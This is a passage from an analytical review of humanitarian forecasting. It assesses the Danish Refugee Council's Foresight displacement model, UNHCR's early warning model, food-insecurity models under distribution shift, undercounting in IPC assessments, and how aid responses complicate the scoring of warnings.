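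The Danish Refugee Council published a forecast for Sudan from its Foresight model in March 2023, a month before the war began. The model predicted that the number of displaced Sudanese would rise from 4.70 million to 4.78 million during the year and then fall slightly in 2024. By the end of 2023 the number was 10.8 million, according to UN Geneva (2024). Foresight had predicted little more than 1% of the increase, so it was no more useful than assuming no change.

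The second row shows how adding countries together hides such a failure. The 2023 report forecast that the total for its 26 countries would rise from 95 million to 96.9 million. The next year's report gave the total as 101 million, according to CSR.dk's *Displacement is going to increase by more than 6.8 million people*. If both reports cover much the same countries, the forecast was only about 4% too low, although it missed two-thirds of the increase. The number of displaced people in Sudan alone rose by three times the increase the model had predicted for all 26 countries.

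The Council acknowledges that Foresight's Ukraine forecast failed because its data ended in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and because the model uses only data from the country people are fleeing, so it would not register a Russian military build-up. According to DevelopmentAid's *Global Displacement Forecast 2022*, the Council expected an increase of fewer than 50,000 displaced people in Europe by the end of 2023. A no-change forecast would also have failed, but unlike Foresight, it would not have been presented as a way to predict crises.

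In March 2025, the Council used its Foresight model to forecast that displacement would rise by 4.2 million that year across 27 countries, which had 93% of the world's displaced people. If the number elsewhere had stayed constant, that rise would have brought the world total to about 127.4 million. The actual total fell to 117.8 million. By this measure, Foresight's forecast was 8% too high, which would still count as an error of less than 10%, but a forecast of no change would have been only about 5% too high.

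The errors in individual countries are more troubling. DevelopmentAid lists Sudan, Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Syria among the countries where the Council expected displacement to increase by the end of 2026. These were four of the five countries where displacement fell most in 2025, according to Arab News' *Forced displacements to soar by 4.2m by 2027, aid group warns* (2026). The two-year forecasts could still come true, but they gave agencies no warning of the returns they had to deal with in 2025.

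A model that uses data only from the country of origin can miss movements caused by other governments, as the Afghan returns show. Iran stopped renewing the papers of over two million Afghans, and Pakistan extended its deportation plan to registered refugees. UNHCR reports that 1.9 million Afghan refugees returned in 2025, mostly against their will, and that on some days more than 40,000 Afghans crossed from Iran. Afghanistan had not become safe, and even perfect data on its economy and security would not have predicted what Iran and Pakistan decided.

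In Syria, human planners did much better than the model. Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. Ten days later, *Nearly one million Syrian refugees expected to return* (Sankar, 2024) reported that a senior UNHCR official expected about a million refugees to go home between January and June. In early 2025, UNHCR projected that 1.5 million refugees and 2 million internally displaced Syrians would return during the year. About 1.34 million refugees and 2 million internally displaced people did. The refugee projection was only 12% too high, which is impressive for a forecast of how many people will move.

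UNHCR's planners had an advantage over Foresight because they knew that Assad had fallen, while Foresight's annual indicators had barely begun to reflect his fall. They could also ask refugees about their plans. The share who intended to return within a year rose from under 2% in late 2024 to 27% in January 2025. These surveys predicted the general trend better than individual decisions, since most recent returns were by households that had not said they planned to go soon. UNHCR's success therefore shows that people can estimate the consequences of an upheaval once they know about it, but it does not show that they could have predicted the upheaval itself.

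The Council's latest forecast has the same weakness. It projects an increase of 4.2 million by the end of 2027, using data that end in 2025. The Council makes clear that the forecast therefore leaves out the Middle East war that began in February 2026. By spring, UNHCR estimated that the war had displaced 3.2 million people in Iran, at least temporarily, and a million in Lebanon. Those estimates add up to 4.2 million, the same as the increase forecast over two years, and the model covers neither country.

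### Predicting sudden increases

*An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a UNHCR model that estimates risks rather than exact numbers. One, three and six months ahead, it estimates the risk that many people will flee a country in a given month and the risk that the outflow will suddenly increase. Because it forecasts a flow, it avoids the main problem with Foresight, but it covers only people who seek refuge abroad and leaves out the roughly 58% of the world's displaced people who are still in their own countries.

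Each month, the model places every country in one of three categories: a sudden increase in flow to above a set threshold, a flow above the threshold without a sudden increase, or a flow below the threshold. Henningsen uses four thresholds, from 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, or about 170 to 2,100 a month. An algorithm identifies sudden increases by detecting points where the average and variability of a country's monthly flow change. The data cover 219 countries and territories over 46 months, although the paper's stated dates, January 2020 to October 2024, span 58 months.

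Henningsen condenses 95 input variables on conflict, the economy, politics, population and natural hazards into five composite variables that retain about 90% of the variation. Most inputs date from when the forecast is made, except conflict, because people may flee as soon as fighting starts. For a March forecast made in December, the model uses the risk of violence that Mueller and Rauh's system predicts for March. This worked better than using past conflict alone, but any error in the conflict forecast carries over into the displacement forecast.

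Three sets of gradient-boosted trees then compare the categories in pairs, and a formula combines the results into one probability for each category. Henningsen tested the forecasts on March to June 2024, using several measures. One is the log loss:

log loss = −average of ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the category that occurred. A perfect score is zero.

| Threshold (people per year) | One month ahead | Three months | Six months |
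|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 25,000 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Sudden increases make up about 3% of cases, other large flows 33% and small flows 64%. The model does better than a forecaster who gave every country these same three probabilities, who would score 0.76. But almost all of that improvement could come from identifying which countries have large outflows, which is easy because the same countries tend to have them month after month. A forecaster who gave every country a 3% chance of a sudden increase, but otherwise always knew whether its flow would be large or small, would score 0.13. That is better than the model, even though this forecaster would have no idea where the next sudden increase would be.

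Henningsen concludes that the model is highly accurate for large flows and good for sudden increases, which are harder to predict. The evidence for the second claim is limited. If 3% of the test cases were sudden increases, there were only about 26 at the lowest threshold and fewer at the others. The paper doesn't report what share of these the model correctly predicted or how many of its predicted increases were false alarms. It compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the most common category, not with a no-change forecast.

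The concordance statistic (equivalent to the AUC) was above 0.79. At about that level, a model might catch 60% of sudden increases and raise a false alarm in 20% of other cases. In 1,000 monthly forecasts that include 30 sudden increases, it would catch 18 of them and raise 194 false alarms, so about one alarm in 12 would be right. That is far better than for conflict after a long peace, mainly because sudden increases in flight are more common than such outbreaks.

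The model's probabilities are also unreliable. At the lowest threshold, its predicted chance of a sudden increase was off by about 10 percentage points on average, and such increases happen only 3% of the time. Giving every country a 3% chance would have been better calibrated, though useless for deciding where to prepare. The model was most overconfident when it put the risk at 30–50%, which might be high enough to persuade an agency to act.

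Scores improve at higher thresholds, and Henningsen infers that major crises give clearer warning signs than small ones. This may be true, but scores would improve anyway because larger flows are rarer. If the three categories made up 1%, 9% and 90% of cases, a forecaster who knew only these frequencies would score 0.36 instead of 0.76. At the highest threshold, the model scores slightly better six months ahead than one month ahead. Warning signs should become clearer as a crisis approaches, so the model is probably relying mostly on lasting differences between countries. Henningsen recommends using the model to support decisions, not as an automatic trigger, which seems right.

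### Where people go

Agencies also need to know where people will arrive. Foresight does not predict this, so the Council assumes that newly displaced people will go to the same places, in the same proportions, as those already displaced. This assumption is reasonable for a long war with established routes, but riskier when a new front opens or a neighbouring country closes its border.

Other projects have worked on a smaller scale. Nair and colleagues cite UNHCR's Project Jetson, which covered Somalia, as an example of operational forecasting. This kind of forecasting predicts displacement weeks ahead for parts of a country so that agencies can assign staff and supplies. In Somalia, an agency could not use a national total to decide which district to prepare. According to Henningsen, Wycoff and colleagues (2023) combined Twitter posts with records of fighting in Ukraine to predict how many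 refugees would reach each neighbouring country.

UNHCR and Brunel University of London have built an agent-based model of Ukrainian refugees' return. Such a model simulates individual people or households, each following rules about when and where to move, and adds up their decisions. UNHCR reports that security, housing and perceived economic opportunities had the strongest effect on returns in all of the several scenarios the researchers ran. These results depend on the rules the researchers chose. They can help a government compare policies, but nobody can check their accuracy as forecasts until events resemble one of the scenarios.

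Most research on forecasting displacement focuses on asylum seekers heading for particular regions, especially the European Union. Henningsen describes a model by Carammia and colleagues (2022) that uses official statistics, a database of events in the news and Google searches to forecast asylum applications in the EU up to four weeks ahead. Boss and colleagues (2024) combine random forests with gradient boosting to forecast monthly flows to the 27 member states. Four weeks may be enough time to staff a reception centre, and border authorities also want such forecasts. But many people who will apply for asylum within a month have probably already left home, so the four-week model can forecast applications well without predicting that anyone will flee.

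Counts of arrivals in Europe also depend on how governments register people. UNHCR warns that the number of Ukrainians granted temporary protection includes some people who re-registered after a visit home, registered in two countries or also applied for asylum. Refugees who reach Europe are also a small and unusual share of the total, since 65% of refugees live in a country next to their own. A model that accurately forecasts asylum applications in Germany may not help an agency in eastern Chad that needs to know how many people will cross from Darfur next month.

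## Why do models fail when a crisis begins?

Forecasts of hunger, violence and flight tend to be weakest at the start of a crisis. One reason is that onsets are rare, so a model has few examples to fit. Another is that a crisis changes the conditions on which the model's formula depends, so they no longer match the conditions behind its data. Statisticians call this mismatch distribution shift. It affects human forecasters too, as FEWS NET's errors about the pandemic in 2020 showed. But models fitted before the pandemic could still identify most of the Ugandan households that were short of food during it, though with many false alarms.

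### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* again stand for a district's inputs, such as rainfall and prices, and *y* for whether it is in crisis some months later. There are two ways to write the probability of each combination:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*)

*P*(*x*) is how often particular conditions occur. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the chance of a crisis under those conditions, which a model estimates. *P*(*y*) is the base rate of crises, and *P*(*x* | *y*) describes the conditions typical of districts in crisis or out of it.

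Sometimes the distribution of the inputs, *P*(*x*), changes, but the same conditions still carry the same risk. Statisticians call this covariate shift. When war in Ukraine disrupted wheat and fertiliser exports, prices soared, and a FEWS NET engineer quoted by Button asks how a global model could account for a shock absent from its data. A model built from decision trees can't, because a tree sorts past cases by cut-offs, such as whether wheat prices have risen by more than 40%, and gives every case beyond the last cut-off the same forecast. If the largest rise in the data was 60%, a rise of 200% gets the forecast for 60%. A linear model would raise its forecast further, but without any evidence that the straight line continues that far.

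The base rate can also change while districts in crisis look much as they did before (label shift). In the FEWS NET data that Machefer and colleagues used, crises made up 10% of cases in the median training period and 21% in the median test period. If *P*(*x* | *y*) stayed the same, a forecaster could correct the model by adjusting its odds, meaning the chance of a crisis divided by the chance of none:

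new odds = old odds × (0.21 / 0.79) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 2.4 × old odds

After correction for the new base rate, a district that the model put at 30% should be at about 51%. But nobody knows the new base rate when a crisis begins. The base rate may also appear to change because the set of places with data has changed, even if hunger hasn't. When Machefer and colleagues kept only complete records, the base rate moved the other way, from 40% in training to 28% in testing.

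The most damaging change is in *P*(*y* | *x*), when the same inputs start to predict different outcomes (concept shift). In ordinary years, a small shop or trade can protect a farming family against a poor harvest. *Anticipating household vulnerability to food insecurity during large-scale crises* (Letta, Montalbano and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which 85% of Nigerians in one survey said that income from such businesses had fallen or disappeared after COVID-19 restrictions began. A model that treated a family business as protection would have underestimated the risk of food insecurity.

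In another possible example, *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data* (Osung, 2026) found that Nigerian households farther from a city had a lower risk of food insecurity in 2024. Osung hypothesizes that growing their own food protected these households when the currency lost much of its value. If this is right, a long journey to market could raise the risk in some years and lower it in others.

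The kind of shift depends partly on what data the model receives. If the Nigerian model had received each family's current income, the lockdown would have appeared as a change in the inputs, and the link between income and hunger might have held. More timely data can therefore turn a change in the link between inputs and hunger into a change in the inputs, which is easier to handle as long as the new values lie within the range of past data.

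### Household models tested on the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusual chance to test predictive models, because researchers had detailed household surveys from just before it. Cao, Kornher and Brandi (2025), in *How robust are machine learning approaches for improving food security amid crises?*, fitted several algorithms to pre-pandemic Ugandan data and used them to predict which households would be food insecure during the pandemic. The algorithms identified 80% of the food-insecure households but wrongly flagged about 40% of the food-secure ones.

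The algorithm that predicted best was XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, with balanced weighting. This weighting makes each group of households count equally in the fitting, however many households it contains. With *n* households in total and *nₖ* in group *k*, each household in that group gets the weight

*wₖ* = *n* / (2*nₖ*)

If 200 of 1,000 households are food insecure, each of them gets a weight of 2.5 and each of the others gets a weight of 0.625. The model is then fitted as if half of all households were food insecure, so it flags more households. This may partly explain why it worked in the pandemic, since a model that flags many households loses less performance when hunger spreads. It would also help explain the false alarms.

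Suppose that 300 of 1,000 households are short of food. A model with these error rates would flag 240 of them and 280 others, a precision of 46%. An agency that chose 520 households at random would reach about 156 of the 300. The model is useful for a programme that can help half the population, but much less useful for one that can help a tenth.

Cao and colleagues also judged algorithms by how much their AUC changed from one situation to another. This is sensible because an algorithm that scores slightly lower in normal times may be the better choice if its score stays steady in a crisis. The 80% and 40% figures describe performance during the pandemic, so they don't measure how much the shock reduced accuracy.

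The models probably still worked because much of what they relied on did not change. Cao and colleagues found that demographic features and assets, which change slowly, were crucial predictors. In a separate study of Uganda's lockdowns, Tampubolon found that whether a household was already food insecure was the most important determinant of whether a lockdown severely affected its food security. The pandemic may have raised the risk for nearly everyone while leaving the ranking of households much the same. If so, a model could still predict which households would suffer most from a shock that had already arrived. Warning that a shock is coming is a different task, which the Ugandan models did not attempt.

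Letta and colleagues ran a similar test in Nigeria and called their results "disappointing". They began with a vulnerability measure from economic theory. For each household, it averages the possible future shortfalls in food, weighted by how likely each is:

*V* = Σ *pₛ* × *dₛ*

Here *pₛ* is the probability of a possible future *s*, and *dₛ* is the household's shortfall in that future, or zero if it has enough, so a surplus in one future can't offset a shortfall in another. Nobody had estimated the probability of a pandemic or what it would do to each household, so that future was missing from the sum and added nothing to *V*, however severe its effects would be.

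The measure missed many of the households that became food insecure. A simple tree-based model predicted too many food-insecure households but did better overall, although Letta and colleagues caution that the two methods aren't directly comparable. The surveys had also switched from visits to phone calls, which could have distorted the results. To check this, the researchers repeated the test using only pre-pandemic data, and the measure still performed poorly. The switch and the pandemic therefore don't fully explain what looks like a failure under changed conditions, because the measure also predicted badly in ordinary years.

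### What analysts expected in the summer of 2020

FEWS NET's analysts knew about the pandemic, which gave them an advantage over any model fitted to earlier data, but this didn't help them. In the summer of 2020 they projected Emergency in parts of Yemen and Sudan for the following autumn, and it did not occur. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of that round's errors to such overestimates.

The analysts could see that the old relation between conditions and hunger might no longer hold, but they had no past pandemic to estimate a new one from. A statistical model with no data on the pandemic would probably have erred in the opposite direction, by producing forecasts based on the old relation. In places that stayed in the same phase, this would have been the better forecast. Expecting more hunger was still reasonable. Research cited by Letta and colleagues found that household food insecurity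 in Nigeria rose by 50% compared with before the pandemic. In Yemen and Sudan, the analysts misjudged how severe the effect would be and how soon it would come.

Smaller shocks also make forecasting difficult. Bertetti and colleagues describe Tahoua, in Niger, where growing terrorist activity made it harder for aid agencies to reach displaced people, and Middle Shabelle, in Somalia, where drought, pests and a lack of money cut the harvest. An analyst could foresee a drought like the one in Middle Shabelle and still misjudge its combined effect with pests and a lack of money.

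Analysts' accuracy nevertheless varied less from round to round than the simple rules' accuracy did. The rule that repeats the assessment from a year earlier was right only 53% of the time in its worst round, 14 points below its average. The rule that takes the worse of the last two assessments was right 64% of the time in its worst round, 10 points below its average. So analysts can adjust to change better than a fixed rule, even if they sometimes adjust too far.

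### New places and misleading measurements

Moving a model to another country can cause the same problems as a change over time. In the herding areas of the Horn of Africa, a failed rainy season dries up pasture and weakens the animals that families sell to buy grain, so a model fitted there would give great weight to rainfall and livestock prices. In a coffee-growing area of Latin America, a family's income may depend more on the world price of coffee and on harvest wages. The same rainfall deficit would indicate a different risk there, and livestock prices might have no predictive value.

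Button offers this as a thought experiment, and some evidence complicates it. Machefer and colleagues grouped districts by which inputs contributed most to their models' forecasts. Most districts in East Africa and most in Latin America and the Caribbean fell into the same group, in which economic conditions contributed most. But the models were fitted to all regions together. The grouping shows which data they used in each place, and is weak evidence that a model fitted only to the Horn of Africa would work in Guatemala.

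A model can also fail because its inputs don't measure what they appear to. FEWS NET's experiment with satellite images of herds, in which cattle sheltering from the midday sun didn't show up, is a good example. What the images record is

visible cattle = actual cattle × share in the open at noon

If almost no cattle are in the open, the count is a poor measure of the herd's size. The share in the open also depends on shade, so a difference in counts between two districts may reflect a difference in tree cover. If a drought stripped the leaves from the trees, more cattle would become visible, and the herd would seem to grow just as its pasture failed.

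More images would not expose the error, because the satellites passed at the same time every day. A model could predict the next noon count very accurately and still be useless for estimating herds. Someone would have to count animals on the ground, or at least take images at another hour.

Surveys can mislead in the same way. The University of Maryland describes a case from the commentary *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026). In East Africa in 2022, some households were in the worst phase of hunger, but the representative survey data did not show it. Analysts recognised that the Household Hunger Scale, a short set of questions about going without food, was not capturing this. They added reports of debt, livestock sales and the condition of the animals, and concluded that the crisis was much more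 severe than the survey indicated.

Anderson says that without human expertise the crisis would have been detected much later. Nobody can test that claim, and several of the commentary's authors work for FEWS NET. A model that received data on debts and animals might also have detected the crisis. But a model fitted to the survey scale alone would have reproduced the scale's error, and someone had to notice that the scale was failing before anyone could add the right data. The freedom to overrule the data also allowed analysts to project an Emergency in Yemen that did not occur.

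### How random tests hide the problem

Many researchers test a model by random cross-validation. They shuffle the rows, divide them into, for example, five parts, fit the model to four and score it on the fifth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. Shuffling gives every part roughly the same mixture of places, months and crises, which removes distribution shift from the test. If a district was in crisis in March and May, a model fitted to those months can easily get April right, but someone forecasting April in real use would not yet have the data for May.

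Osung measured how much a random test can flatter a model, using a survey of 39,974 Nigerian households in 1,380 small areas. The scores are AUCs:

| How the test households were chosen | Gradient-boosted trees | Logistic regression | Lead of the trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.773 | 0.681 | 0.092 |
| From survey areas left out of the fitting | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.035 |

Each area contains about 29 households with identical figures for rainfall, conflict and location. Under the random split, nearly every area has households in both the training and the test data. The trees can use the shared figures to identify an area and predict the hunger level found there in training, without learning what causes hunger in general. Logistic regression is too simple to do this, so its score hardly changes when no area appears in both sets.

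Osung then fitted the models to five of Nigeria's six regions and tested them on the sixth, repeating this for each region. Logistic regression beat both the boosted trees and a random forest in all six. The boosted trees had performed much better on the random test, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would have chosen a worse model for a region without survey data.

In Uganda, however, boosted trees did best. The two studies measure food insecurity differently and test different kinds of change. Cao and colleagues tested their models on later periods within one country, while Osung tested on new places within a single survey. An algorithm that handles one kind of change may not handle the other, so a test should match the intended use. Machefer and colleagues tested their models on later months, which suits forecasting in countries that already have assessments. Their tests did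 not leave out whole countries, so the scores give little evidence of how well the models would work in a country that has never had an assessment.

Their study also suggests how quickly a model can become outdated. In the main test, they refitted the model for each four-month window. In another part, they fitted HistXGBoost once, to data from before 2023, and tested it on data from January 2023 to May 2024.

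| PR-AUC, three months ahead | Refitted every four months | Fitted once, before 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| IPC | 0.885 | 0.80 |
| FEWS NET | 0.876 | 0.72 |

Part of this gap may have causes other than ageing, because the two tests cover different months and PR-AUC depends heavily on the base rate. Still, anyone planning to fit a model once and use it for years should expect scores closer to the right-hand column.

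Even a test in date order can include information from the future. Machefer and colleagues, for example, filled gaps in their price data by drawing a straight line between the known values. If grain cost 100 in February and 200 in April, the missing March price becomes 150, although nobody in March could have known that prices would double. The effect is probably minor in most months, but prices move most sharply when a crisis begins, so any unfair advantage would be greatest in the cases that matter most.

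An average over many test periods can also obscure a poor score in one of them. If a model scores 90% in nine quiet periods and 50% in the period when a war begins, its average is 86%. Researchers could easily publish the score for the worst period next to the average, as Bertetti and colleagues did for two of their simple rules.

### Retraining, reweighting and wider margins

Refitting the model when conditions change takes time. If a war begins in March and the model forecasts three months ahead, nobody can add March to the training data until the June assessment shows what followed. The refitted model's first forecast is then for September, six months after the war began. The new cases would also be a small share of the training data. In the FEWS NET data that Machefer and colleagues used, a four-month window added about 2,300 cases to a typical training set of 52,000, or roughly 4%. Refitting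 helps with a long war or a gradual change in climate, but not with the first months of a shock.

Giving recent data more weight would let the model adapt faster, but it may leave the model with almost no information about rare events such as famine. If the weight of a case halves every two years, the Somali famine of 2011 has about half a percent of the weight of a new case by 2026.

A more careful method gives extra weight to past cases that resemble the present, whenever they occurred. To correct for a change in the inputs, each past case gets the weight

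*w*(*x*) = *P*now(*x*) / *P*past(*x*)

If a combination of high prices and low rainfall is three times as common now as in the past, reweighting counts each past case of it three times. But if a combination has never occurred before, its past frequency, the denominator of the weight, is zero and there is no case to weight. Reweighting also assumes that *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of an outcome given the conditions, has stayed the same, and a lockdown or a blockade may well have changed it.

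Forecasters can at least try to detect that conditions have changed, for example by fitting a second model to tell recent inputs from old ones. If it does no better than guessing, the inputs haven't visibly shifted. This needs no new assessments, so it can work within weeks. Checking each input separately is simpler but produces many false alarms. With 83 inputs and the usual 5% significance level, about four would seem to have changed every month by chance.

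Machefer and colleagues propose monitoring how much each type of data contributes to the forecasts. In the Palestinian territories, the contribution of conflict data jumped by 79% in October 2023. This shows that such a monitor can respond quickly, but the war was already widely reported. The monitor is more useful for changes that nobody has noticed, such as a price series that has stopped updating. It also can't detect a change in *P*(*y* | *x*) before the outcomes arrive, or show whether the forecasts are now too high or too low.

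The last remedy is to admit more uncertainty. A common method, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a range around each forecast. If 90% of past forecasts were within 20,000 people of the actual number, the next forecast gets a range of 20,000 either way. The range will contain the outcome about 90% of the time, but only if future errors resemble past ones. When a new war begins, they don't, and the range is too narrow for the same reason that the forecast is wrong. Forecasters can widen the range once they detect a shift, but they can't determine from past data how wide to make it. A range wide enough to be safe might put a district's risk of crisis anywhere from 5% to 70%. That justifies sending someone to look, but it doesn't help an agency choose between districts.

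In a 2021 review cited by Letta and colleagues, McBride and colleagues argue that models can accurately predict only the kinds of situation already in their data. They recommend simulating extreme scenarios. An agency could ask, for example, what would happen if wheat prices tripled while a port was closed. This would let it plan for events that its model would never forecast, but someone would have to assume how families would cope with such prices. FEWS NET's analysts had to make the same kind of assumption about the pandemic in 2020.

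## How can a forecast be checked when the outcome is uncertain or aid changes it?

Researchers can check a hunger forecast only against a later assessment, which may itself be wrong. The largest study of these assessments suggests that analysts usually count too few hungry people. A forecast may also bring aid that prevents the crisis, which makes a good warning look like a false alarm. Both problems arose in northern Gaza in 2024, when experts projected an imminent famine, food deliveries rose, and nobody could measure the outcome well.

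### Checking assessments without a true measure

Analysts cannot observe food insecurity as directly as rainfall or a price, so they infer it from people's answers about meals, diets and the sale of belongings. *Classifying Acute Food Insecurity Using the Household Hunger Scale* (2020) notes that there is no "gold standard" for testing such indicators. *Inside the black box* reports that Maxwell and colleagues (2023) found it extremely difficult to distinguish Phase 4 from Phase 5 even after interviewing and observing households at length.

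In 2022, the IPC commissioned the first outside study of its accuracy. The researchers compared the IPC's classifications with the survey data that the working groups had used. *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses* explains that, ideally, they would have compared each classification with the experience of everyone in the area. Erin Lentz, Hope Michelson and colleagues, who had earlier built the Malawi model, published the main results in *Nature Food* in 2025 as *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*.

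### Bunching below the Crisis threshold

Lentz and colleagues examined 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023. Most working groups round the share of people in Phase 3 or worse to the nearest 5%, so an area recorded at 15% is one step below the 20% threshold for Crisis. Nothing about hunger changes at 20%, so the number of areas should change gradually from one value to the next. A surplus just below the threshold suggests the threshold influenced the analysts' estimates. Economists use the same method to detect people who report incomes just below a tax threshold.

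The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out values near the line, to estimate how many areas would have each value if the line didn't exist.

| Recorded share in Phase 3 or worse | Number of areas compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The surplus at 15% is about as large as the three shortfalls combined, as one would expect if working groups had moved areas from above the line to below it.

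This inference assumes that the true distribution is smooth. The recorded distribution has other peaks, at 40% in Afghanistan and at 50% in South Sudan and Yemen, so analysts may simply favour some round numbers. It is also surprising that the shortfall is smallest at 20%, because a group that wanted to avoid declaring a Crisis could most easily lower an estimate from 20% to 15%. Perhaps some groups lower estimates from 20% while others settle on 20% for areas that belong at 25% or 30%. The surplus is good evidence that the Crisis threshold affects estimates, but it doesn't show how far any estimate moved.

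The authors' manuscript also states that 46% of areas classified as Stressed probably belong in Crisis, but this doesn't follow. If the curve predicts 100 areas at 15% and there are 146, the surplus is 46 of 146, or 32%, and that share applies only to the areas at 15%.

### How many people do the assessments miss?

The study's best-known figure comes from a different test, which used 1,849 of the assessments, in 15 countries, for which the researchers had the survey indicators that the working groups had seen. They calculated the share of people in Phase 3 or worse that each indicator implied and averaged the results. If three indicators implied 40%, 30% and 14%, for example, the average would be 28%, and a group that recorded 20% would have undercounted by eight percentage points.

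By this method, 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with the IPC's 226.9 million. The difference of 66.2 million is 23% of the higher figure, so the assessments may miss more than one in five such people. The IPC assessed the same areas in successive rounds, so both totals count some people several times, and 66.2 million isn't the number missed at any one moment. Bunching explains little of the gap, since Lentz and colleagues attribute only about 4.3 million of it to areas near the 20% line.

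The average is a debatable standard, since the IPC trains its working groups not to average. The group in Tete, Mozambique, had good reason to discount an alarming diet score, but this method would treat such a judgement as a possible undercount. The researchers left out each indicator in turn and still found undercounting, so no single faulty indicator explains it. But they accept that in some countries the IPC's cut-offs for several indicators may be too low, which would make the average too high.

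The evidence that the IPC undercounts is stronger than the estimate of how much. Undercounting outweighed overcounting in 25 of 27 rounds of assessment, and it was greater where the indicators disagreed. Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the groups worry about being accused of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". Donors and analysts the team interviewed commonly suspected that figures were inflated. However, the researchers found no undercounting of people in Phase 4 or worse, so the result doesn't suggest that the IPC overlooks the most severe hunger.

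The IPC's summary of the study it commissioned, reproduced by EDGE Lab (2024), reports the undercounting. It also lists the researchers' recommendations, including reviewing the cut-offs, comparing each consensus with an automated calculation and repeating the study after five years. In a later statement about Gaza, the IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) defended the consensus method as the best way to interpret evidence beyond a single survey. Lentz and colleagues also want to keep the method, but the committee's defence doesn't address whether the groups' judgements tend to be too low.

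The commissioned study found that projections were neither systematically higher nor lower than later assessments, but both could be wrong in the same direction. If 25% of an area's people are in Phase 3 or worse, but analysts first project 15% and later record 15%, the projection counts as correct. Accuracy scores such as the 78% that Bertetti and colleagues found for FEWS NET have the same limitation, because they are based only on whether projections match assessments.

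### What a model learns from these assessments

A model fitted to IPC phases estimates the chance that analysts will record a crisis. If they never record one where there is none,

*P*(recorded crisis) = *P*(crisis) × *P*(recorded | crisis)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 districts with similar conditions are in crisis, but working groups place 60 of those 300 just below the crisis threshold. A model fitted to the records will give each district a 24% risk, when the true figure is 30%. If later assessments have the same bias, the model will appear perfectly calibrated. A rival model that gave the true 30% would have a slightly worse Brier score, 0.186 against 0.182. A researcher who chose between them by Brier score would therefore choose the model that reproduces the undercount.

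The bias may also vary from place to place. If survey indicators disagree most in war zones, for instance, working groups will undercount most there, and the model will underestimate the risk where it matters most. And if the groups became less cautious, recorded crises would increase even if hunger didn't.

Model builders could avoid some of this by predicting a survey measure directly, such as the share of households that report severe hunger. Their forecasts would then be subject to errors in that measure, like those that made a hunger scale misleading in East Africa in 2022.

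### When a warning prevents the crisis

Even perfect assessments would not solve the second difficulty, which is that aid can change the outcome enough to make a forecast's score misleading. In the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, Michelson says of the IPC's analyses that "if they are correct, they are in a sense always wrong", because a successful response averts or lessens the crisis. "Always" is too strong, since many warnings bring little aid, and aid often reduces hunger without ending a crisis.

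A forecast can be conditional on agencies sending no more aid than they have already planned. An unconditional forecast describes what will actually happen, so the forecaster must also predict how agencies will respond:

unconditional risk = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀

Here *r*₀ is the risk of a crisis without extra aid, *r*₁ is the risk with it, and *a* is the chance that the aid arrives. If the risk is 80% without extra aid and 20% with it, and the aid has a 50% chance of arriving, then a conditional forecast of 80% and an unconditional forecast of 50% are both correct. IPC projections are closer to conditional forecasts because they count only aid that was already likely, but evaluators score them against what happened.

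A hypothetical system covers 100 districts and warns of a crisis in 40 of them. Without extra aid, 32 of those 40 would have a crisis, as would 3 of the other 60. The middle column below shows the results if agencies send aid to all 40 and prevent 24 of the 32 crises.

| | Agencies ignore the warnings | Agencies send aid | No warnings or extra aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises | 35 | 11 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 65% | 65% |
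| Precision | 80% | 20% | undefined |
| Sensitivity | 91% | 73% | 0% |

The system's accuracy score is highest when nobody acts on its warnings. When agencies do act, there are 24 fewer crises, but the score is no better than that of a system that never warns.

The same reasoning can excuse a bad system. If a system warned of 40 crises when only 8 were coming, and aid prevented none of them, its precision would also be 20%. A forecaster who attributes false alarms to aid therefore needs evidence that the aid arrived and worked.

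One way to estimate what would have happened without aid is to compare areas just above a trigger, which receive aid, with areas just below it, which don't. Conditions in the two groups should otherwise be nearly the same. Bunching undermines this comparison at the IPC's 20% line. If working groups deliberately place some areas below the line, those areas may differ from the ones left above it.

### Performative prediction

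Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a mathematical form, which they called performative prediction. In most of statistics, a forecast has no effect on the outcome. Here the data *z* come from a distribution *D*(*θ*) that depends on *θ*, the model in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of loss(*z*; *θ*), with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

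A model is performatively stable if refitting it to data collected after its forecasts are in use would not change it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes this as a fixed point, where forecasts are calibrated against the outcomes that follow when people act on them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a forecast as an intervention with a direct causal effect on the outcome, an approach that suits hunger warnings well.

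Stability can be a bad thing in a warning system. Suppose again that the risk of a crisis is 80% without extra aid and 20% with it. Suppose also that agencies respond more often to worse forecasts, so that the chance of aid equals the forecast, *p*. The actual risk is then

0.8 − 0.6*p*

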